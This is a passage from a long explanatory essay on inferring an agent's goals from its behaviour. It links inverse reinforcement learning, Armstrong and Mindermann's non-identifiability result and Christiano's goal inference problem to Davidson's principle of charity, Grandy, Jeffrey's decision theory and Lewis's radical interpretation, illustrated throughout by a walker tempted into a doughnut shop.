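# Attributing goals to an observed policy when interpretation is underdetermined

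## Why helping someone means deciding what they want

Goal attribution means working out what an agent wants from what it does. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. When a colleague picks up an umbrella on the way out, we assume she wants to stay dry. In the second half of the twentieth century, several philosophers asked what makes such attributions correct. W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson approached the question through language, and David Lewis and Daniel Dennett through belief and desire. Around 2000, computer scientists began to write programs that take in a record of behaviour and compute a goal that would explain it, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Both groups faced the problem that an act alone does not show whether it expresses a goal or is a failed attempt at a different one.

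Before a program can act on a person's behalf and do better than the person would have done unaided, someone has to decide what the person was trying to do. Otherwise "better" has no meaning. A program that only predicts people's behavior doesn't need this decision. If it correctly forecasts that someone will miss the train, it does not matter whether the person overslept or never meant to travel.

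### The walker and the doughnut shop

At lunchtime, a person starts walking along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which is open. The route passes a doughnut shop, and the person goes in, buys a doughnut and eats it.

The walker may simply have wanted a doughnut, or may have wanted lunch at the café but given in to temptation once the doughnuts were close. The walker may also have wrongly believed that the café had closed for the day and settled for second best. Or the walker may go in at that corner every day out of habit and have given lunch no thought.

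The example comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), where an agent named Alice crosses a small grid map towards a vegetarian café and ends up in a doughnut shop. Their map also has a second branch of the doughnut shop nearer to Alice's starting point, so her path is a poor one whichever meal she preferred. The researchers asked 31 people to explain the path in their own words, without telling them anything about the agent's tastes or knowledge. Some wrote that the agent had not known about the nearer branch, some that she might like the further one more, and some that the temptation had been too strong. Mistaken belief and preference were more common explanations than temptation. In another experiment, the subjects first saw two earlier trips that suggested the agent liked the café, and they knew that she had accurate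 information. These subjects rated temptation as the best explanation. The path was the same in both experiments, so the background information must have made the difference.

### Policies, rewards and planners

Formal work on the problem starts with an environment, which consists of states, the situations that can arise; actions, the things the agent can do; and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. For the walker, a state is the place, the time of day and what the walker has seen so far. At the corner, the walker can turn in or walk on. Walking on almost certainly leads to the next block, though roadworks could prevent it.

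A policy is a rule for what an agent does, or how likely it is to do each thing, in every situation. One lunchtime walk is a tiny sample of the walker's policy, which also covers what the walker would do in the rain, with a friend along, or after reading a notice about the café's opening hours.

A reward function assigns a number to each situation, action or transition according to how good it is for the agent, and researchers use it to represent a goal formally. Suppose that lunch at the café is worth 10 to the walker and a doughnut 6. Most models also include a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value. If the café is three steps past the corner and γ is 0.9, lunch there counts for 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 at the moment of choice, and an agent that maximises reward walks on. If γ is 0.8, lunch counts for only 5.12, and the same agent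 stops for the doughnut, even though the rewards assigned to the two meals have not changed.

A planner connects an agent's goal to its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define it as a mapping from a reward function to a policy that contains all of the agent's rationality, limits and biases. They write this as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. A planner and a reward function that together yield the observed policy form a decomposition of it. Mistaken beliefs and habits belong to the planner, since they affect what the agent does about its goals but not the goals themselves. With discounting set aside, the four stories about the walker are four decompositions of the same turn at the same corner.

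| Reading | Reward function | Planner | Help that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | doughnut 10, café 6 | takes the best option | order the doughnut ahead |
| Temptation | café 10, doughnut 6 | doubles the value of anything within reach | suggest a street that avoids the shop |
| Mistaken belief | café 10, doughnut 6 | takes the best option among places the walker thinks are open | mention that the café is open |
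| Habit | the turn gives no clue | repeats yesterday's turn | ask, before the corner, where the walker means to eat |

Help that suits one interpretation of the walker's behavior can be useless or harmful under another. Telling the walker that the café is open doesn't help if they already know and can't resist doughnuts. A detour that avoids the doughnuts deprives a doughnut lover of lunch. Regular doughnut deliveries would look like excellent service if judged only by how many the walker ate, but they would make the walker's life worse if the doughnuts were a temptation.

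Temptation and mistaken belief have the same reward function in the table but call for different help, because the help in those rows has to work through the walker's own decisions. A system that fetched lunch itself could bring the same café meal in both cases, and would need the planner only to infer the goal.

The technical literature describes errors in both directions. In an essay on IRL with a wrong model of the person, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. If the program assumes that people know all the relevant facts, it will conclude that the traveller wanted something else, such as a walk. They also imagine a pilot who is attacked and hits back by reflex, and ask whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values. The same doubt arises if the walker is acting from habit, and the record of movements does not resolve it. Peysakhovich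 (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, studied simulated agents whose choices come from two decision systems at once. IRL that treated such an agent as a single rational actor could infer the wrong goals and recommend interventions that lowered the agent's overall utility.

### Why copying the person is not enough

An amplifying system starts from a person's policy and tries to serve the same goals more competently than the person does. Imitating the person instead would avoid any guessing about goals. An imitation can be useful, and it may work faster than the person or never get tired, but it repeats the person's mistakes. A perfect copy of the walker turns in at the doughnut shop whether the walker did so by choice or by mistake, and nothing in the copy distinguishes the two.

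The word "amplify" comes from Christiano (2016), in *Capability amplification*, which describes turning a weak policy into a better one, typically by running the weak policy many times. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats. Christiano et al. present the method partly as a way around IRL, which they think needs a model of human cognition that no data could determine, because nobody observes the ground truth about human preferences. "Amplifying system" is broader and covers any method of improving on the person.

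Some of the difficulty may come from limited data and computing power. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed a thought experiment that removes both limits, and called the remaining problem the "easy goal inference problem". It assumes unlimited computation and the complete human policy, written out as a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. This standard is deliberately low, since it doesn't require exact numbers or the one true description of the person's values.

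Even so, Christiano considered the problem wide open. Asking the person what they want often helps in practice, but it doesn't solve the problem, because speaking is also behaviour. The table already contains the walker's answers to "did you really want that doughnut?" and every follow-up question. Each answer may be candid, confused or polite, and somebody has to decide which.

Machine learning normally prefers whichever model predicts the data more accurately, but once the person's whole policy is known, prediction is already perfect. All four readings in the table predict the turn at the corner, so accuracy can't distinguish between them. Christiano argues that more accuracy only leads to better mimicry. To do better than the person, a system needs an explicit model of the person's mistakes, so that it can discard those parts of the policy and keep the rest. Christiano calls that model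 "the main affair".

An amplifying system that accepts the decomposition (p, R) keeps R, replaces p with a more competent planner p*, and acts on p*(R). It treats any difference between p*(R) and the original policy p(R) as error. Two decompositions of the same policy, (p₁, R₁) and (p₂, R₂), agree about everything the person does or would do, so no test of predictive accuracy can favour either. Yet p*(R₁) can lead to the doughnut shop while p*(R₂) leads past it. The choice of error model therefore determines the outcome, unless the system can help in some way that does not depend on a guess about goals.

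Christiano concedes that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains. Assuming that people choose sensibly apart from some random noise works tolerably well for driving from one place to another, though it probably fails for designing a city or running a company. His concession is fair, but the assumption can fail in narrow domains too. The walker is only choosing lunch, yet temptation pushes the same way every day, unlike random noise, so a program that averages over many days will treat it as a preference.

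Science may not eventually supply the correct error model, meaning an account of how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals. Christiano doubted that writing one down would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. A principled answer to what the brain is optimising might also well be reproductive success, which people don't want an assistant to maximise for them.

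### Missing data, underdetermination and indeterminacy

Three different complaints can hide behind the remark that "we cannot tell what the walker wanted", and they call for different responses.

The mildest kind of underdetermination is an ordinary lack of data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a simple example. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Looking in the shopping bag would settle it. Much of the uncertainty about the walker is of this kind. If a sign at the corner says the café is open, and the walker reads it, believes it and turns in anyway, the mistaken-belief reading is ruled out.

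A goal is underdetermined when all the permitted evidence fits several incompatible attributions equally well. Suppose the permitted evidence is the walker's entire policy, written as a lookup table. The walker turns in at the shop whether or not the sign is there. Asked the evening before, the walker books a table at the café, but abandons the booking when passing the shop the next day. On the temptation reading, the evening choice reveals the walker's goal and the lunchtime choice goes against it. On another reading, a doughnut really is worth more to the walker when hungry at midday, and the evening booking was the mistake, because the walker is bad at imagining tomorrow's appetite. Both readings match every entry in the table, but someone who accepts the first would help by making a booking the walker cannot cancel, while someone who accepts the second would ignore what the walker says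 in the evening.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. They distinguish this result from two milder ambiguities that IRL researchers already knew about. First, multiplying every reward by ten, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so a helper loses nothing by not knowing the scale. Second, observing a fully rational agent in one environment may not fully reveal its goals, because certain choices never came up, but observing it in enough other environments would. Not knowing the planner is worse, because observing more environments need not help. To choose among the reward functions that fit, an interpreter needs an assumption about what counts as a goal or as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and observing behaviour alone cannot supply it.

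Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that there is no fact about which of the fitting attributions is correct. In *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, A. W. Moore explains the difference using two incompatible accounts that are both compatible with all possible evidence. The choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact still makes one true and the other false, and indeterminate if no fact does.

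The distinction goes back to Quine, who thought that translation between languages falls on the indeterminate side. Noam Chomsky objected that every science goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because rival translations of the same speaker remain even after we settle on one complete theory of nature, with all its physical facts. His claim about belief was less sweeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* reports his view that states of the believer's nervous system make most attributions of belief true or false, but that in some cases, such as a professed belief in the essential nobility of man, nothing in the nerves or in any possible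 behaviour may settle the question.

We don't know which of these describes the walker, and we can't find out from the lookup table. Craving and settled preference may be different brain states that happen to produce the same movements. If so, there is a fact about the walker's goal that behaviour underdetermines, but another kind of evidence might reveal it. Or the walker may have no such difference in states, and may simply lean one way in the evening and the other at noon. Christiano allowed for something close to this, and thought cognitive scientists were more likely to conclude that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

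Davidson was relaxed about rival interpretations, comparing them to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, two ways of recording one temperature. That comparison reassures someone who only wants to describe the walker, but it reassures a helper much less, because the helper's choice between the two accounts affects whether to make the booking binding. If the walker has a definite goal that behaviour merely underdetermines, the helper can be wrong about it and has reason to look for evidence beyond behaviour. If the goal is indeterminate, no fact about the walker will settle which reading is right, and the helper has to justify the choice on other grounds.

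## Davidson's principle of charity

Davidson asked what it would take to understand a stranger without a dictionary or any prior knowledge of what the stranger thinks. He took the set-up from Quine, who in *Word and Object* (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker calls "Gavagai!", and the linguist tentatively writes "Lo, a rabbit". Quine called this work radical translation. The linguist can observe only what people say and what is happening around them when they say it. To translate longer sentences, the linguist has to divide utterances into words and match them with English words, but no observation bears directly on where to divide them. Quine pointed out that "gavagai" might just as well mean "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there are rabbit parts. With matching changes elsewhere in the translation,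 either meaning fits everything the speakers do.

### What the interpreter has to go on

Davidson changed the task from translation to interpretation. A translation manual pairs sentences with sentences, and someone could memorise one for Urdu and Finnish without understanding either language. An interpreter states the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. Davidson borrowed the form of these statements from the logician Alfred Tarski: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Tarski had relied on translation to define truth, whereas Davidson took the concept of truth as given and used it to explain meaning.

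Speakers understand endlessly many sentences, so the interpreter's theory has to derive the truth conditions of all of them from a finite list of words and rules. This requirement also rules out some bad theories. A theory could correctly state that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, since snow is white and grass is green. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Donald Davidson* explains that a theory that pairs "Schnee" with grass fails when a speaker points at snow and says "Das ist Schnee!", because it makes that sentence false.

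The interpreter's first evidence is that a speaker holds a certain sentence true. We can often tell this before we know what the sentence means. But whether the speaker holds it true depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes. "Gavagai!" might mean that there is a rabbit, and the speaker has seen one, or it might mean that there is a hare, and the speaker has mistaken a rabbit for a hare. We could work out either the meaning or the belief from the other, but at the start we know neither. The walker at the doughnut shop presents the same kind of problem, since one turn at the corner reflects both what the walker wants and how the walker goes about getting it.

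Davidson's solution is to hold belief constant while working out meaning. The interpreter notes that a speaker holds "Gavagai!" true on an occasion when a rabbit is in view. After enough similar cases, the interpreter concludes that speakers of this language hold the sentence true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. The interpreter then assumes that people are usually right about what is in front of them, and infers that "Gavagai!" is true if and only if there is a rabbit in view. That assumption is part of what Davidson called the principle of charity.

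### Coherence and correspondence

Charity has two parts. The first, coherence, is the assumption that the speaker mostly reasons logically. Suppose that whenever a speaker accepts a sentence, they reject the same sentence with the word "nix" added. The interpreter can guess that "nix" means "not" only by assuming that the speaker doesn't readily accept contradictions.

Correspondence is the assumption that the speaker mostly believes what the interpreter would believe in the same position. It matters most for sentences about things in plain view, like rabbits and rain. A speaker has many more ways to reasonably disagree with the interpreter about gods or electrons.

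*Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004), a posthumous essay collection, gives rough rules about where agreement matters most. Agreement on general regularities usually matters more than agreement on single cases, and agreement on what anyone can see matters more than agreement on what is hidden or inferred. The interpreter should also try to preserve the speaker's sense of what is evidence for what. Davidson was unsure how precise these rules could be.

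*One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (Argumenta, 2017) points out that the two parts of the principle, correspondence and coherence, can conflict. For example, a speaker who has good reason to think that every rabbit in the valley died last winter might insist that a rabbit in a bush is a brown stone. Under correspondence, we should credit the speaker with seeing a rabbit, but under coherence we should attribute the false belief that it is a stone, because that belief fits everything else the speaker thinks. In such cases, Davidson favored whichever reading makes the speaker easiest to understand overall.

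### From choices to meanings

Davidson came to this subject from experimental psychology. In the 1950s he and his colleagues at Stanford studied how people choose between gambles, and in the Argumenta volume Harnay and Rème trace his later theory to the difficulties of those experiments. Subjects grew optimistic after a run of wins and pessimistic after a run of losses. The dice carried nonsense syllables, and people became attached to a syllable that had come up three times in a row. The psychologist Ward Edwards was also testing whether people's preferences changed when an offer described the same gains and losses in a different order. Davidson later concluded from this "wording effect" that experimenters assume they know what their descriptions of the options mean to the subject, and so take for granted part of what they need to find out.

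Davidson's "unified theory" does not make that assumption. The interpreter starts with evidence of which of two sentences an agent would prefer to be true, without yet understanding either sentence. From the pattern of these preferences, the interpreter tries to work out what the agent believes, wants and means.

Preferences can reveal beliefs. Davidson describes a climber who wants a view of the next valley and can climb either an easy mountain, which may have the view, or a hard one, which certainly does. Suppose the climber values the easy climb with a view at 2, the hard climb at 1, and the easy climb without a view at 0. The easy mountain is then the better choice only if the climber thinks the chance of a view there is above one half, so the choice shows something about the climber's beliefs. This works only if we already know the values. The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to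 work out both beliefs and values, by first identifying a proposition that the agent thinks exactly as likely as its negation and then building a scale of value from bets on it. But an interpreter can't offer bets to someone whose language they don't speak, so Davidson turned to a theory by Richard Jeffrey that doesn't need bets.

Jeffrey's theory measures how welcome it would be to learn that a sentence is true. A tautology, such as "it will snow tomorrow or it won't", is no news and scores 0. If a sentence is good news, its negation can't be good news too. The interpreter uses this fact to look for an expression that joins two sentences and means "not both". Joining a sentence to itself with "not both" produces its negation, and a longer combination produces a tautology. Davidson argues that the expression must mean "not both" if the agent is not indifferent to everything and never ranks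 both a sentence and its supposed negation above the supposed tautology. The interpreter can then use it to define "not", "and", "or" and the other logical connectives.

Degrees of belief and desire come next. Write des(s) for how welcome the truth of s would be, prob(s) for how likely the agent thinks it is, and ¬s for its negation. Since "s or ¬s" scores 0,

prob(s) × des(s) + prob(¬s) × des(¬s) = 0.

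The two probabilities add up to 1, so

prob(s) = 1 / (1 − des(s)/des(¬s)).

Davidson's example compares "there is no nuclear war tomorrow" with "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow". Suppose both would be equally welcome news and score 1. Peace scores so low because the person expects it anyway. If nuclear war scores −99 and not finding a quarter scores −0.01, the formula gives a probability of 0.99 for peace and about 0.01 for finding the quarter.

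Finally, the interpreter works out the remaining meanings. If the agent becomes confident that a sentence is true whenever the coffee is ready, and loses that confidence when the coffee isn't ready, the sentence probably means that the coffee is ready. Sentences about less visible things get their meaning from what the agent treats as evidence for them. If the interpreter has translated one sentence as "there is a patter on the roof", accepting that sentence should make the agent more confident of the sentence that means "it is raining".

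Davidson wanted to show that the pattern of preferences contains enough information to recover beliefs, desires and meanings together. He did not think that anyone learns a language this way. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find the first step puzzling, because it is unclear how an interpreter could tell whether someone picks a sentence because they want it to be true or because they believe it. Davidson expected an interpreter using a wrong test for preference to notice the error, because the results would make no sense. That is plausible for most wrong tests, but he did not show that it holds for all of them.

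### Why charity is not optional

Davidson thought an interpreter has no choice but to apply the principle of charity. He took the name from Neil Wilson, but also used "rational accommodation", which is less misleading because "charity" suggests choosing to give people the benefit of the doubt.

1. What makes a belief the belief that it is about to rain, rather than some other belief, is its content.
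2. Two things fix the content of a belief or desire: the objects and events that typically cause it, and its connections with the person's other attitudes.
3. Those connections are largely rational. Someone who thinks it is about to rain and wants to stay dry will tend to take an umbrella. If they also think that whenever it rains it pours, they will expect a downpour.
4. A state that lacked most of these connections would not be a belief about rain.
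5. In the simplest cases, the best guide to what a belief is about is whatever regularly causes it, so most simple beliefs are true.
6. Anything that has beliefs and desires is therefore largely coherent and largely right about its surroundings, and an interpreter has to treat it that way.

Davidson called charity "the only policy available if we want to understand other people". On this view, if we found no reason in what a creature did, we would have no grounds for saying that it thinks at all, even foolishly. It is therefore no accident that people turn out to be fairly reasonable.

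The argument depends heavily on how many connections a belief can lose before it stops being that belief. Davidson gave no threshold, and said explicitly that there is no definite list of basic principles of rationality. The argument gives good reason to reject the idea of a creature with many beliefs and no coherence, but much less help in choosing between two readings of a person who comes out fairly sensible on both. All four readings of the walker are coherent enough to pass this test, since even the tempted walker knows the way to the café and can tell a doughnut from a salad.

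One could also object that the argument is too quick to infer what exists from what we can understand. Davidson held that a creature nobody could understand in our terms, even in principle, would lack what we mean by "thoughts". Hattiangadi and Stefánsson instead assume that there is a fact about what an agent believes and that the interpreter succeeds only by finding it. If they are right, charity might sometimes give the wrong answer even if we cannot do without it.

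### Desires and irrational acts

Davidson applied the same reasoning to desires and values. To understand someone, we have to find that they want many of the things we would want, because we can say where their tastes differ from ours only against that shared background. We don't have to pretend to agree with them. An interpreter who finds that the walker wants food, comfort and company can also make sense of the walker caring far more than most people about doughnuts.

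Davidson supports this by saying that the objects of people's beliefs and values also cause those beliefs and values, so the interpreter should look for causes that both parties share. This works better for beliefs than for desires. A rabbit in the bush can cause the belief that it is there, but this afternoon's lunch can't cause this morning's desire for it. Past lunches can explain where the walker got the idea of lunch, but they don't show how much the walker wants one today. Charity about desires therefore seems to give a stronger guarantee that we can recognise what people want than that they rank those things as we do.

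The principle of charity allows for irrational action. Davidson described staying up late to argue about politics with a friend, knowing that neither would change the other's mind and not even enjoying it. His friend's views exasperated him, which gave him a reason to go on, but he judged that he had better reasons to stop. Philosophers call acting against one's own best judgement akrasia, or weakness of will. Davidson argued that this kind of irrationality is always a conflict within the person, and that neither the action nor any single belief is irrational by itself.

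Another of Davidson's stories shows why this matters. Coming home one afternoon, he walked into the house next door by mistake. His neighbour's wife offered him a drink. Some of the furniture was new and the rest had moved. He explained each oddity away (she was being kind, his wife had been rearranging things) until he noticed that the whole room was a mirror image of his own. He went wrong by inventing strange explanations when, by his own standards, he should have considered another hypothesis much earlier. His belief that he was at home was not irrational in itself. We can make this diagnosis only because we can credit him with many sensible beliefs about houses, neighbours and furniture.

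Such cases are harder to explain than to describe, because we normally explain an action by giving the reasons for it, which makes it look reasonable. Davidson's answer was that one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it. This often happens between people. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* recounts, I want you to come into my garden, so I grow a beautiful flower there, and you develop a craving to look at it. My desire causes your craving but isn't a reason for it. Davidson suggested that something similar can happen within one mind if it has partly separate compartments.

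This leaves room for the temptation reading of the walker. The walker can judge that lunch at the café would be best, all things considered, and still turn in at the doughnut shop because the craving affects them regardless of that judgement. But charity requires the walker to have such a judgement and to show it somehow, perhaps in what they plan, say or regret, so an interpreter can't call just any behaviour a mistake. Davidson adds that the more flamboyant the irrationality we ascribe to someone, the less clear it is how to describe any of their attitudes.

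### Does research on bias refute charity?

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) told people about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent of one group of students chose the second answer, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists have found many such errors, and people tend to make them in the same direction. If the principle of charity says that people are rational, these findings seem to count against it.

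The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1981) argued that no experiment could show that ordinary people reason by faulty rules. He thought that our standards of good reasoning come from ordinary people's considered intuitions, and that the same intuitions show what rules people have. Wrong answers must therefore be slips, illusions or signs that someone has not studied the mathematics. Stephen Stich rejected this argument in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), which defended the possibility of widespread irrationality. He argued that people can stand by a bad rule after thinking it over, as some gamblers do when they insist that red is "due" after a run of black. If so, considered intuitions are a poor standard of good reasoning, and Cohen's appeal to them does not rule out the possibility that people reason by faulty rules.

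Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) argues that perfect rationality is not a sensible requirement. Using a truth table to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent requires a row for every combination of true and false, so 138 independent beliefs need 2^138 rows, or about 3.5 × 10^41. A computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would not finish in twenty billion years. Cherniak concluded that someone with beliefs must make some of the inferences that follow from them, but not all.

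To call the Linda answer a mistake, psychologists have to assume that the students understood "probable" and "bank teller", believed what they had just read, and were trying to answer the question. Davidson's argument needs little more than these assumptions. Some critics of the experiment dropped one of them, suggesting that students took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", which makes the popular answer sensible. As in the "gavagai" problem, we can attribute either an odd belief or an odd meaning. The experiments rely on charity even when they reveal error, so they do not refute it. But charity understood this loosely gives us almost no information about how often people reason badly.

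The unified theory has a more serious problem because it assumes that an agent is equally pleased by any two logically equivalent sentences and that their preferences fit Jeffrey's axioms. Real people's preferences often violate these axioms. Davidson knew this from his own experiments. Harnay and Rème report in the Argumenta volume that he described the decision theory he had tested as "eminently testable, and palpably false". An interpreter studying a biased person might find no expression that behaves exactly like "not both", in which case the rest of the procedure could not begin.

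Davidson replied with an example about renting a house. Someone prefers a large house at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, and the medium one to a small one at $600, because each step up in size seems worth the extra money. But the same person prefers the small house to the large one, because $400 is too much extra. Under decision theory, these preferences are inconsistent. Davidson imagined the renter objecting that these were only Davidson's standards. Davidson thought he should never have argued the point, because everyone already subscribes to the principles of decision theory, whether they know it or not, in the sense that nobody could have preferences without mostly conforming to them. But his argument shows only that preferences need a good deal of consistency, not that they need the particular kind Jeffrey's axioms describe. The renter's preferences lack that kind and still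 seem perfectly intelligible.

### The man with the martini

Richard Grandy raised a different objection in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). He accepted that interpretation needs a guiding principle but denied that charity is the right one. Suppose Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man at the party who has a martini is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him, and happens to be a philosopher. If we want to make as many of Paul's remarks true as possible, we should say that he is talking about the man in the garden. But Paul means the man in front of him, and is wrong about both the drink and the profession.

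Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead. The beliefs and desires we attribute to someone, and their connections to the world, should form a pattern as similar as possible to our own. Since we would probably have taken the water for a martini too, we should attribute that mistake to Paul. We should not credit him with a true belief about a man he has never seen, because we can't explain how he would have acquired it.

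Davidson could accept nearly all of this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his talk of maximising agreement was misleading, and that a good interpreter will attribute a false belief when the speaker's history and psychology make that more reasonable. On this reading, charity and humanity lead to the same interpretation of Paul. The wording still matters, because an interpreter who simply counts true beliefs will misread people whose mistakes have good explanations. If a notice on the café door said yesterday that it would be closed today, the walker probably thinks it is closed, even though it has opened after all. Assuming the walker knows it is open would make it look as if the walker preferred the doughnut.

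The principle of humanity has its own weakness because it uses the interpreter as the model. Stich later argued that when we describe people in terms of beliefs, we are in effect judging how similar they are to us, and we do this less well the more they differ. An interpreter who has never been tempted by a doughnut may suppose that the walker just likes doughnuts best, while one who gives in every day may attribute temptation to everyone. Both are asking what they would have been thinking in the walker's place, and both may be wrong.

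### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Even if the interpreter does everything right, more than one theory of the speaker will fit the evidence. People's behavior tests the theory as a whole, so the interpreter can change the meaning assigned to one sentence and compensate by changing other meanings or beliefs. Davidson accepted this without concern, comparing it to measuring temperature on either of two scales or weight in grams or ounces. On this view, meaning is the structure that all the acceptable theories share (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

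Some rival interpretations differ only in the way that Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature do. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and a simple rule (multiply by 1.8 and add 32) converts one reading into the other without losing anything. Similarly, suppose one interpreter translates a speaker's word as "rabbit", another translates it as "undetached rabbit part", and each adjusts the rest of the translation to match. If both go hunting with the speaker, they will go to the same bush and bring back the same animal.

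According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, critics including William Child and Ian Hacking have doubted that the indeterminacy in Davidson's theory is always so superficial. A thermostat heats the room equally whether we set it to 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Two interpretations differ as harmlessly as that only if they agree about everything we want to use them for. The two readings of the walker's abandoned café booking call for different help, which gives us a reason to share the critics' doubt.

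The measurement of belief in the unified theory raises a similar doubt. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that two assignments of belief and desire can both fit all of an agent's preferences in the way Jeffrey's theory requires, yet differ on which of two claims the agent thinks more likely. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two rooms is warmer, so the two assignments differ by more than a choice of scale.

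## Why choices alone do not fix beliefs and desires

The theory that Davidson took from Jeffrey rests on a representation theorem. This kind of mathematical result shows that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms, we can describe the person as having degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and a numerical value for each outcome, and as always preferring the option with the higher expected value. Two typical axioms are transitivity (anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water) and completeness (the person can compare any two options).

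Suppose the walker thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the café is open, and values lunch there at 10, a doughnut at 6 and a wasted walk at 0. Walking on has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is more than the doughnut's 6. A representation theorem lets us do the reverse and infer probabilities and values from a large enough set of preferences. This works only if a single pair of probability and value functions fits the preferences, so we need to know how many pairs a given theorem allows.

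Frank Ramsey's theorem appeared in 1931. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley notes that it influenced Leonard Savage, who published his own theorem in 1954, as well as Jeffrey, Davidson and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who supplied the proof for Jeffrey's theory.

| Theorem | What the person ranks | What the ranking fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | outcomes, and gambles on them | one probability function, and values up to a choice of zero and unit |
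| Savage | acts, each listing what would happen in every possible state of the world | the same |
| Bolker and Jeffrey | propositions, by how welcome each would be if true | a family of probability and value functions that can disagree about which of two propositions is more likely |

The representational project, as *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) calls it, tries to work out a person's beliefs and desires from their choices alone. It holds that choices show preferences and that preferences determine beliefs and desires, as Ramsey's and Savage's uniqueness results seemed to establish. The paper traces the project to mid-twentieth-century behaviourists who were too impressed by those results. The project also assumes that the person maximises expected value. This fixes every part of the planner in advance except the person's beliefs, which are hard to separate from their values.

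### Trading belief against value

Someone is indifferent between two raffle tickets. One wins an ice cream tomorrow if it is sunny, and the other wins the same ice cream if it isn't. The person may give each kind of weather a probability of 0.5 and value the ice cream at 1 in either, so that each ticket is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Or the person may give sunshine a probability of only 0.25, but value the ice cream at 2 in the sun and at 2/3 otherwise. The tickets are then worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. Both interpretations fit the indifference because the choice depends only on the products, and a higher value can make up for a lower probability.

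Suppose a helper knows from a good forecast that the chance of sunshine is 0.5. If the person values the ice cream equally in any weather, the tickets are still equally good. If the person values it at 2 in the sun and 2/3 otherwise, the sunny ticket is now worth 1 and the other only 1/3. An amplifying system would normally replace a person's mistaken beliefs with better ones, and its advice would then depend on which of the two accounts it used.

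Savage's theorem rules out this trade by requiring each consequence to have the same value in every state of the world. If the person enjoys ice cream more in the sun, then "ice cream in the sun" and "ice cream in the rain" must count as different consequences. Jeffrey's theory has no such requirement, and the trade remains possible even if we know how the person ranks every proposition. Suppose an employee expects one of three things to happen next month.

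| Event | Pessimistic reading: probability, value | Optimistic reading: probability, value | Product on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.2, 5 | 0.4, 2.5 | 1 |
| No change | 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 0 | 0 |
| Dismissal | 0.5, −2 | 0.3, −3.33 | −1 |

The pessimist thinks dismissal the most likely of the three and the optimist thinks promotion is, yet they rank everything in the same order. For example, "promotion or no change" has a value of 2 for the pessimist and about 1.43 for the optimist, and comes second to "promotion" for both. To get from one reading to the other, we choose a number c, here 0.2, and apply two rules to every proposition A:

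P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + c × V(A))

V′(A) = V(A) / (1 + c × V(A))

The factor 1 + c × V(A) cancels when we multiply the new probability by the new value, so the products stay the same. The new values rise whenever the old ones do, so the ranking also stays the same. Mathematicians call this a fractional linear transformation. Any c works if it keeps the factor positive for every proposition. If outcomes could be good or bad without limit, only c = 0 would work, and the probabilities would be unique. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's values are unbounded in this way, and they think it would be strange if having beliefs required such values.

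### Lewis and Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about an ordinary man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed that the interpreter should ascribe beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. If Karl's arm goes up, those beliefs and desires should make raising it a good idea. The interpreter should also assume that Karl learns from experience roughly as we do and shares our most basic values.

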